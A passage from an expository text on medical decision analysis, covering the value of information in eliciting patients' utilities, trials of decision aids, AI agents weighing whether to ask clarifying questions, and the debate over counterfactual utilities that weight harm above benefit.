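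Real interviews give imperfect information. Suppose the two functions are again equally likely and an interview identifies the right one 80% of the time. If the result points to her voice, surgery has an expected utility of 3.2, so she should wait, which has an expected utility of 4. If it points to length of life, she should have surgery, which has an expected utility of 6.8. The average of 4 and 6.8 is 5.4, compared with 5 for surgery without an interview, so the interview is worth 0.4. An interview that is right 60% of the time is somewhat informative but worth nothing. Surgery would still have an expected utility of 4.4 if the result pointed to her voice, so she should have surgery whatever the result.

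The same reasoning can show which patients to ask about their utilities. The two invented women considering prenatal diagnosis had thresholds of 1 in 50 and 1 in 800. If every plausible set of utilities gave a threshold within that range, a woman with a 1 in 20 risk should have the test and a woman with a 1 in 2,000 risk should not. A utility interview could help only women whose risk falls within the range. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that the utility of an outcome that cannot occur in a particular case does not affect the decision.

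A health service makes the same choice for many patients, so a better estimate can be worth far more to it than to any one of them. The operation that cost £12,000 more than tablets had an estimated gain of 0.5 QALY, with a standard error of 0.1. At £25,000 per QALY, perfect information about the true gain is worth about 0.03 QALY per patient. For 10,000 patients that comes to about 307 QALYs, or £7.7 million, which is the most any study of the gain could be worth. At £35,000 per QALY, the operation is more clearly worth its cost, and the limit falls to about £0.9 million. Both figures allow only for random error in the estimate. If the trial was biased, learning the true gain could be worth much more.

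### Asking only what the decision needs

A full utility interview can take hours, and many of its questions may not affect the choice. In *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, Ha and Haddawy (1997) proposed ruling out as many options as possible before asking any difficult questions. They assumed that a person's utility is a weighted sum of scores for separate attributes, such as survival and cost, and that a computer program has the scores but not the weights. If one option's expected score is at least as high as another's on every attribute, the first option is at least as good whatever the weights are, and the program can discard the second.

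They tried this on 1,022 plans for testing and treating clots in the deep veins, each scored on death, a clot reaching the lung, bleeding and cost. Comparing the scores left 91 plans. The program then picked bleeding and lung clots, the two scores that ranked these plans most differently, because a trade-off between them was likely to rule out the most plans. Giving bleeding half the weight of a lung clot left 25 plans, and a further trade-off with death left four.

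The questions did not cover how much money it was worth spending to avoid any of these outcomes. But the answers gave actual weights as well as ratios, and the weights had to add up to 1. Ha and Haddawy note that they could therefore have worked out the weight on cost and found the best plan.

The weighted sum is a strong assumption. QALYs multiply length of life by its quality, so a treatment can average higher on both and still produce fewer QALYs. Suppose length and quality are each scored from 0 to 1, and one treatment gives an even chance of scoring 1 for length and 0 for quality, or the reverse. It averages 0.5 on each but never produces any QALYs. Another treatment has a 25% chance of each of those results and a 50% chance of one-third on both. It averages only 0.42 on each but produces some QALYs. The numbers come from an abstract example in Ha and Haddawy's paper. They prove that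 the problem disappears if the scores vary independently, but length and quality of life often don't.

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a program that uses earlier patients' answers to decide what to ask the next patient. It starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from a database of earlier interviews. At each step, it works out which strategy is best on average and the expected loss from acting on it without asking more questions. If that loss is above a set limit, the program asks the question with the highest value of information and updates the distribution.

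Each question is a single step of a standard gamble. After the woman answers, the program asks whichever question is now most useful, often about a different outcome, rather than changing the percentages until she is indifferent.

Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on utilities from 51 pregnant women who were considering prenatal diagnosis. They estimated the distribution from four-fifths of the women, tried the program on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested it on everyone. The ranges in the table are for different maternal ages.

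| | Looser limit on expected loss | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Largest number of questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss of utility | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest loss of utility | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The model had 108 outcomes, so asking even one question about each would have taken far longer. The first few questions were usually easy because the percentages were well away from the point where the woman would be indifferent. But the largest loss under the looser limit was more than a quarter of the distance between the worst and best outcomes. A woman whose values are unusual may need more than the average number of questions.

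The test was also easier than clinical use would be, because the program took its answers from utilities the women had already given, so they could not get tired or contradict themselves during the questioning. The result is good evidence that most utility questions are unnecessary for this decision, but weaker evidence that real patients would get the right recommendation after answering three or four.

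### Thinking takes time too

Delay can make deliberation harmful even when the questions are free. Suppose the larynx patient needs two months to find out what matters most to her, and by then surgery would be worth 7 instead of 8 if the answer is length of life. Finding out first now gives an average of 5.5, which is half the gain it gave without the delay. If surgery's value fell to 6, she would do just as well to choose at once.

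Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general version of this idea. They treated each step of thinking as an action, worth taking if the expected improvement in the final choice outweighs the loss from the delay. Someone who insisted on justifying every step this way would face a regress and never begin, because working out whether to keep thinking also takes time, and so does working out whether that calculation is worthwhile.

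One solution is to work out the most the patient could gain from more information. If perfect information is worth 1 to her, a better way of choosing questions cannot gain her more than 1. If that limit is small, a rough rule is good enough, such as asking two more questions and then deciding. She has to adopt the rule without proving that it is the best one, but she can know that a better rule would gain her little.

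Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by valuing each step as if it were the last before acting. Chajewska and colleagues value each question the same way, because considering every possible sequence of later questions and answers would take far too much computation.

The shortcut can end the questioning too early. Suppose surgery with a speech valve is worth 7 to a patient who could both accept the sound of her new voice and manage the valve's daily care, and 0 to anyone else. Waiting is worth 4. If she has an independent 50% chance of meeting each condition, learning that she meets one raises the expected utility of surgery only to 3.5, which is still less than waiting, so neither question is worth asking by itself. Asking both has a one in four chance of showing that surgery is better by 3, for an average gain of 0.75.

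### Trials of decision aids

The DiAMOND trial put patients' own utilities into the formula. The patients were pregnant women who had had one caesarean and had to choose between another and a planned vaginal birth. Montgomery, Emmett and colleagues (2007), in *Two decision aids for mode of delivery*, randomly assigned 742 women in south-west England and Scotland to three groups. The first received usual care. The second also used a computer program that described the possible outcomes for mother and baby and gave their probabilities.

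The third group received usual care and a decision analysis. According to *The DiAMOND trial protocol* (Montgomery 2004), these women read descriptions of the outcomes and rated each one on a visual scale, without seeing the probabilities. A hidden decision tree combined their ratings with the probabilities, and each woman received a printout recommending the option with the highest expected utility.

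One main outcome was decisional conflict, a score from 0 to 100 for how uncertain a person feels about a choice. Compared with usual care, the score was 6.2 points lower with the information program (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 8.7) and 4.0 points lower with the decision analysis (1.5 to 6.5). The protocol cites research suggesting that a difference of about 5 to 7.5 points separates people who make a decision from those who delay. The average reduction was within that range for the information program but below it for the decision analysis.

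The other main outcome was the type of birth. In the decision analysis group, 37% of women gave birth vaginally, compared with 30% under usual care and a rate similar to usual care with the information program. Montgomery and colleagues concluded that decision analysis might substantially affect national caesarean rates, but the adjusted odds ratio was 1.42 with an interval of 0.94 to 2.14, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

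Even a clear change in the type of birth would not show that the women had chosen better. The planned outcomes did not include complications for the mother or baby, so the trial is not evidence about their health. The recommendation also depended on the gaps between the women's ratings, which rating scales measure poorly.

*A patient decision aid to support shared decision-making on anti-thrombotic treatment* (Thomson, Eccles and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial of 109 people over 60 with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The blood thinner warfarin lowers that risk but can cause serious bleeding. According to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Decision Analysis in Routine Treatment II* (2002), the trial began with one group using a full decision tool, one using a shortened version, and one receiving advice based on written guidelines.

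The full tool included a standard gamble. In a side study of 30 patients, researchers watched consultations and interviewed patients. Murtagh, Thomson and colleagues (2007), in *Qualitative methods in a randomised controlled trial*, report that the gamble confused people and was unlikely to produce valid data on their values. The researchers dropped the group using the full tool in October 2003.

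Among patients not already taking warfarin, 4 of the 16 who used the shortened tool started it, compared with 15 of the 16 who received guideline advice. Decisional conflict immediately after the clinic was slightly lower with the tool, by 0.18 points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.34). Thomson and colleagues call this difference comparable to the effect of other decision aids, and warn that lower use of an effective treatment may have important effects on health. Thirty-two patients are far too few to show a difference in strokes.

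The lower use of warfarin might still have been right for these patients. *Preference-based antithrombotic therapy in atrial fibrillation* (Man-Son-Hing, Gage and colleagues, 2005) reviewed eight studies with 890 patients and found that the stroke risk at which people preferred warfarin varied widely. In six of these studies, fewer patients would take it than guidelines advised. But the trial can't show whether its patients acted on settled values or had misunderstood the risk. Without the standard gamble group, it compared shared decisions with direct advice, so it did not test the expected utility formula.

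More recent trials have mostly tested tools that inform people and help them think, and have found small effects. *Assessment of Shared Decision-making for Stroke Prevention in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, published in 2020, tested a tool that shows patients their own stroke risk and compares the drugs on issues they care about. The tool improved how doctors and patients made the decision, but it did not significantly change treatment choices, knowledge or decisional conflict.

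For births after a caesarean, *The effectiveness of decision aids for pregnancy related decision-making*, a review from 2022, covers both DiAMOND and an American trial from 2014 that compared a computerised aid with a brochure. In the American trial, decisional conflict was 3.4 points lower with the aid. The review gives an interval of −8.49 to −1.69, but an interval centred on −3.40 with that lower limit would end at +1.69. That interval includes zero, so the difference may well be due to chance.

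*Birth choices for women in a positive birth after caesarean clinic* found no overall difference in decisional conflict when women in a specialist clinic received an additional decision aid, but women who were unsure at the start showed a larger fall (P = 0.04). This fits the theory, since information is worth most to someone close to the threshold, but a single subgroup result is weak evidence.

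### When the calculation itself is wrong

We calculate the value of information from the same model that the information is supposed to improve, so overconfidence makes asking look pointless in the cases where it would help most. Suppose the larynx patient's doctor is 95% sure that length of life matters most to her, and so calculates that asking her is worth only 0.1. If asking has a disutility of 0.5, the doctor will recommend surgery without asking. But if only half of such patients put length of life first, asking is actually worth 1, and the doctor will be wrong about half of them.

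The formula also never gives free information a negative value, because a chooser who understands how reliable the information is can ignore it. This doesn't hold for a clinic that takes unreliable answers at face value. If the standard gamble confuses patients, a program that treats their answers as accurate may recommend a worse option than the doctor would have chosen without asking.

A different problem arises when the model omits an outcome that matters to the patient. Chajewska and colleagues' model covers the type of test, whether the fetus has Down syndrome, loss of the pregnancy, knowledge of the fetus's condition and future pregnancies. A woman might also care about whether testing would cause a lasting quarrel with her partner. The program would never select a question about that, however many questions there was time for, because nothing in the model depends on the answer. A doctor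 can ask whether anything else matters to her. This takes almost no time, but the formula can't be used to calculate the question's value, because the model doesn't contain the answers that would make it useful.

### AI agents that can ask or act

Developers of AI agents face a similar choice when a user's request leaves something out. The agent can ask, which takes the user's time, or act on a guess. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate the probability of each thing the user might want, simulate the possible answers to a question, and ask it only if the expected gain exceeded a set penalty for asking.

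A common alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a fixed level, which ignores what is at stake. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a correct guess of an animal was worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10. A question that raises the chance of being right from 70% to 80% is worth 0.1 for the animal and 1 for the diagnosis. If asking a question lowers utility by 0.5, only the question about the diagnosis is worth asking.

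Across four kinds of task and several costs, their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers set the utilities and costs, and the models supplied both the probabilities and the imagined answers. If a model gave high probability to a wrong guess about the user, the method would therefore undervalue asking, as the overconfident doctor did.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measured how well agents pick questions without such a method. They gave four leading language models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and withheld some facts that the agent could learn only by asking. A solver scored each fact's importance by the largest regret possible under the safest plan made without it. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of maltose changed the best blend. The true price of glucose syrup lowered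 the best possible profit but left the best blend unchanged, so asking about it was worth nothing.

The agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32% to 41% of those that did not, so they were only slightly selective. When they had to ask for facts, 58% to 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when they received every fact at the start. Some facts mattered only in combination. In one task, a 25-minute limit on rides had no effect on its own but changed the best plan when combined with the other facts, so an agent that valued each question separately could have skipped asking about it.

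## Should harm done count for more than benefit missed?

An ordinary expected utility calculation gives the same weight to a death that a drug causes and a death that it could have prevented. Many people think that causing a death is worse. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) proposes building that judgement into the utility function. *Starting Small* (Christy and Kowalski, 2024) uses such a function, in which harm counts double. But the best choice may then depend on how many patients the treatment kills who would otherwise have lived, and even a perfect trial usually cannot show that number.

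### A utility that includes what would have happened

The proposed utility function is u(d, y₀, y₁):

- d is the decision, 1 for treating the patient and 0 for not treating.
- y₀ is what would happen to the patient without treatment, 1 for survival and 0 for death.
- y₁ is what would happen to the same patient with treatment, on the same scale.

Only one of the two outcomes ever occurs. An ordinary utility function uses that one alone, while a counterfactual utility function uses both. There are four types of patient, and if harm counts double and treatment is free, treating them changes utility as follows:

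| Type of patient | Without treatment | With treatment | Change in utility from treating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by treatment | Dies | Survives | +1 |
| Killed by treatment | Survives | Dies | −2 |
| Survives either way | Survives | Survives | 0 |
| Dies either way | Dies | Dies | 0 |

When a treated patient dies, an ordinary utility function cannot distinguish the second type from the fourth.

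### Why a perfect trial cannot settle the question

Suppose a trial so large that chance plays no part finds that 50% of patients survive without treatment and 60% survive with it. If the treatment kills a share *h* of patients, the other shares follow:

- Killed by treatment: *h*
- Saved by treatment: 10% + *h*
- Survive either way: 50% − *h*
- Die either way: 40% − *h*

No share can be negative, so the share harmed, *h*, can be anything from 0 to 40%, and the share saved is always 10 points higher. If harm counts double, the expected utility of treating is (0.1 + *h*) − 2*h*, or 0.1 − *h*. This ranges from +0.1 to −0.3, so the trial does not show whether treating is better than not treating. More patients would not help, because the trial observes each patient's outcome either with treatment or without it, never both. If harm and benefit counted equally, *h* would cancel out and the expected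 utility would be +0.1.

The range is sometimes narrow. The share of patients a treatment kills cannot exceed the share who would survive without it or the share who die with it. If a disease is always fatal without treatment, *h* is zero. If 97% of treated patients survive, *h* is at most 3%.

When the range is wide, the chooser needs a rule for ranges, such as minimax regret. In this example, a chooser following that rule would reject the treatment, although ten more patients in every hundred would survive with it. The chooser would accept the treatment only if survival with it reached two-thirds.

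Ben-Michael and colleagues applied such rules to right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors pass a tube into the artery that leads to the lungs. They used the records of 5,735 intensive care patients. On average, the procedure appeared to raise deaths within 30 days by 4.5 percentage points. As they gave more weight to harm, their rules recommended the procedure for fewer patients. Rarely using the procedure led to a higher estimated death rate than following a policy that weighted harm and benefit equally. But under the equal-weight policy, the procedure might have killed up to 6% of patients. These estimates assume that the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival.

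### Can other evidence narrow the range?

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, explain how records of patients who chose their own treatment can help set a minimum for *h*. Suppose 75% of patients survive when they choose for themselves, compared with 60% when everyone receives the treatment. Then at least 15% survive when they choose but would have died if everyone were treated. These patients must have gone without the treatment, and it would have killed them. So *h* is at least 15%, and treating everyone has a negative expected utility if harm counts double. This works only if the trial and the records describe the same kind of patient.

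An ordinary utility function would also favour letting these patients choose, since more of them survive. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud argue that supporters and opponents of counterfactual utilities will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

The way researchers randomise patients also provides a little evidence. Christy and Kowalski (2024), in *Counting Defiers*, imagine a doctor who offers three of six smokers money to quit. Two of those three quit, and so does one of the other three. There were 20 ways to pick the three smokers. If the money deters nobody from quitting, 8 of the 20 would have produced this result. The number is 6 if the money deters one smoker who would otherwise have quit, and 12 if it deters two. The result therefore slightly favours the possibility that it deters two.

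*Starting Small* applies the method to a real trial of vitamin C for sepsis. Two of the 14 treated patients died, compared with 9 of the 14 in the control group. The explanation that best fits this result is that the vitamin would save 21 of the 28 patients and kill the other 7. That would produce the observed result about 15% of the time, compared with 13% if the vitamin killed nobody, and the difference is far too small to show that vitamin C killed anyone. All four decision rules that Christy and Kowalski compared favoured treatment, even when harm counted double.

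### The Russian roulette example

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) challenges the proposal with an example that Mikhaeil retold in a May 2026 blog post, *The Application Matters*. Someone has to play Russian roulette with a gun that has one bullet in six chambers, but may switch to a gun with one bullet in seven. Switching lowers the chance of death from 1/6 to 1/7, so the player should obviously switch.

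To apply the asymmetric utility function, Gelman and Mikhaeil treat what each gun would do to the player as a fixed but unknown fact and assume the two facts are independent. The chance that switching saves the player is then 1/6 × 6/7, or 6/42. The chance that it kills a player who would have survived is 5/6 × 1/7, or 5/42. If harm counts double, the expected utility of switching is 6/42 − 10/42 = −4/42, so the player should keep the more dangerous gun. Any weight on harm above 1.2 gives the same advice.

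The advice assumes that the two guns' results are independent. If the second gun killed only players whom the first would also have killed, switching would have an expected utility of +1/42. But this is a weak defense of the rule, because a player who wants to live has no reason to care how the two guns' results are correlated.

Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution is to calculate the chance of survival with each gun first, then compare the two. Switching then improves everyone's chance, so the extra weight on harm never applies. They would keep the original calculation for a different case, in which a snakebite is fatal without an antidote. One antidote fails in the one-sixth of patients with a certain genetic condition, and another fails in the one-seventh with an unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, but changing antidotes would kill particular people because of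 a trait they already have. A trial would give the same survival rates in both cases, so a doctor would need to know why patients died to choose the right calculation.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, object that the solution is not unique. Several formulas give the same utility when each outcome is simply life or death, but they differ when the inputs are probabilities. One of them again recommends the six-chamber gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil's version always picks the gun with the higher chance of survival, as an ordinary utility function would.

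### Which option counts as doing nothing?

Strzalecki (2026), in *Hippocratic utility and Status Quo Bias*, raises a problem that would remain even if doctors knew exactly how many patients each drug kills. In his example, a drug from 1926 saves 10% of patients and a drug from 2026 saves 20%. A doctor who gives harm enough extra weight may have to stay with the old drug. If harm counts triple, for instance, the expected utility of switching falls from +0.1 to −0.1.

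Now suppose chemists had discovered the two compounds in the opposite order. Patients would respond to each exactly as before, but the more effective compound would be the established one, so the extra weight would favour it. The doctor's choice between the same two compounds would depend on which was discovered first. Strzalecki doubts that anyone who wants to do no harm would want that.

He accepts that there may be a case for giving harm extra weight when the alternative is no treatment. But if the old drug is available without a prescription, untreated patients may take it anyway, and "no treatment" then means much the same as the old drug. Someone who gives harm extra weight in one case but not the other has to explain how the cases differ. A doctor could avoid the problem by always giving extra weight to the harms of one compound, but patients would then die because of a chemical difference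 with no moral importance.

A new drug may also warrant caution because it could have long-term side effects that trials have not yet revealed, but Strzalecki thinks an analysis should include that uncertainty explicitly. A hospital may fear lawsuits too, because a family may find it easier to sue when a treated patient dies than when an untreated one does. The extra weight on harm would then reflect the cost of a lawsuit rather than the ethical reason.

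### The proponents' answer

Koch and colleagues reply that the right utility function depends on the application. They apply the roulette probabilities to a courtroom decision, in which a judge can either release someone before trial or require cash bail. About 83% of defendants would avoid rearrest if released, and 86% would with bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm that the state causes by coercion. An earlier version of the argument, which Mikhaeil quotes, was about a physician who prefers standard care.

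The courtroom example does not clearly support counterfactual utilities. Bail burdens everyone who has to pay it or go to jail, including people who would never be rearrested, and an ordinary utility function can account for that burden. But Koch and colleagues are right that one absurd application does not refute a utility function that might be sensible elsewhere.

They also answer the charge of incoherence. Consider three treatments, each equally likely to give any of three health scores:

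- A: 2, 4 or 9
- B: 1, 6 or 8
- C: 3, 5 or 7

Suppose a doctor prefers whichever treatment is more likely to give a patient the better result, and the results are independent. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, the doctor prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Koch and colleagues reply that "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" are different things to have preferences about, and they prove that preferences of this kind can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. This shows that the theory is consistent, but a doctor who faces the pairs one at a time could still switch from C to B, from B to A, and from A back to C.

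Koch and Imai proved in 2025 that trial data can always determine the expected utility only if the utility function is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. With two options, every such function leads to the same choice as some ordinary utility function. So a doctor choosing between two options cannot give extra weight to harm in this way and also be sure that a trial will settle the choice.

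### Doing harm and allowing it

Ben-Michael and colleagues introduce their proposal with the trolley problem, in which the driver of a runaway trolley can let it kill five people or turn it onto a track where it will kill one. Many philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it, and the extra weight expresses this distinction as a number. If harm counts double, turning the trolley has a utility of 5 − 2 = 3, so the driver should turn it. Turning would be wrong only if the weight were above five. No finite weight can express the view that killing is wrong however many people it saves.

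Sarvet and Stensrud describe the same distinction in medical terms, as errors of commission versus errors of omission. They doubt that doctors' duty to avoid harm depends on this distinction. Drawing on the ethicists Beauchamp and Childress, they argue that when outcomes are uncertain, a doctor fulfils the duty by meeting a standard of due care. If two drugs have the same average survival rate, but some patients would die on one and live on the other, a doctor can meet that standard by prescribing either, whatever happens to the patient. They therefore propose defining harm as giving a treatment whose expected utility, based on what the doctor knows about the patient, is lower than the alternative's.

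The history of "first, do no harm" does not support a precise weight for harm relative to benefit. Mikhaeil notes that the phrase is not in the Hippocratic Oath, and that Cedric Smith traced it to the seventeenth-century English physician Thomas Sydenham. The ancient *Epidemics I* tells doctors "to help, or at least to do no harm". The physician Louis Lasagna pointed out that obeying the modern phrase literally would deny everyone important treatment, and he thought doctors should balance possible gains against possible harm. Mikhaeil reads the principle as a commitment to respect each patient rather than a rule for calculating the best treatment, and says the patient should help weigh the benefits and risks.

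*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) turns the principle into a limit, maximising the benefit to a population while keeping harm to individuals at an acceptable level. Doctors talk about safety in a similar way, but the limit applies to the same unknown share of patients whom the treatment harms. In the trial with 50% and 60% survival, nobody could promise that the treatment kills fewer than 5% of patients, because the true figure might be 40%.

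### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Suppose two treatments both raise survival from 50% to 60%. One saves 10 patients in every hundred and kills none, while the other saves 50 and kills 40 who would have lived without it. Someone who uses an ordinary utility function must accept that the treatments are equally good. A defender can answer that a patient who doesn't know how she would respond to either treatment has a 60% chance of survival with both. Someone who gives harm extra weight can prefer the first treatment, but survival rates alone aren't enough to tell the two apart, and weighting harm this way may lead to choices that result in more deaths.

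Even someone who counts only survivors has a reason to find out whom a treatment kills. If doctors could identify the 40 patients whom the second treatment would kill, much as a genetic test could identify the right antidote for a snakebite, they could leave those patients untreated, and all hundred would survive. No test could raise survival above 60% with the first treatment, just as no test of the player could show which gun to choose in Russian roulette.
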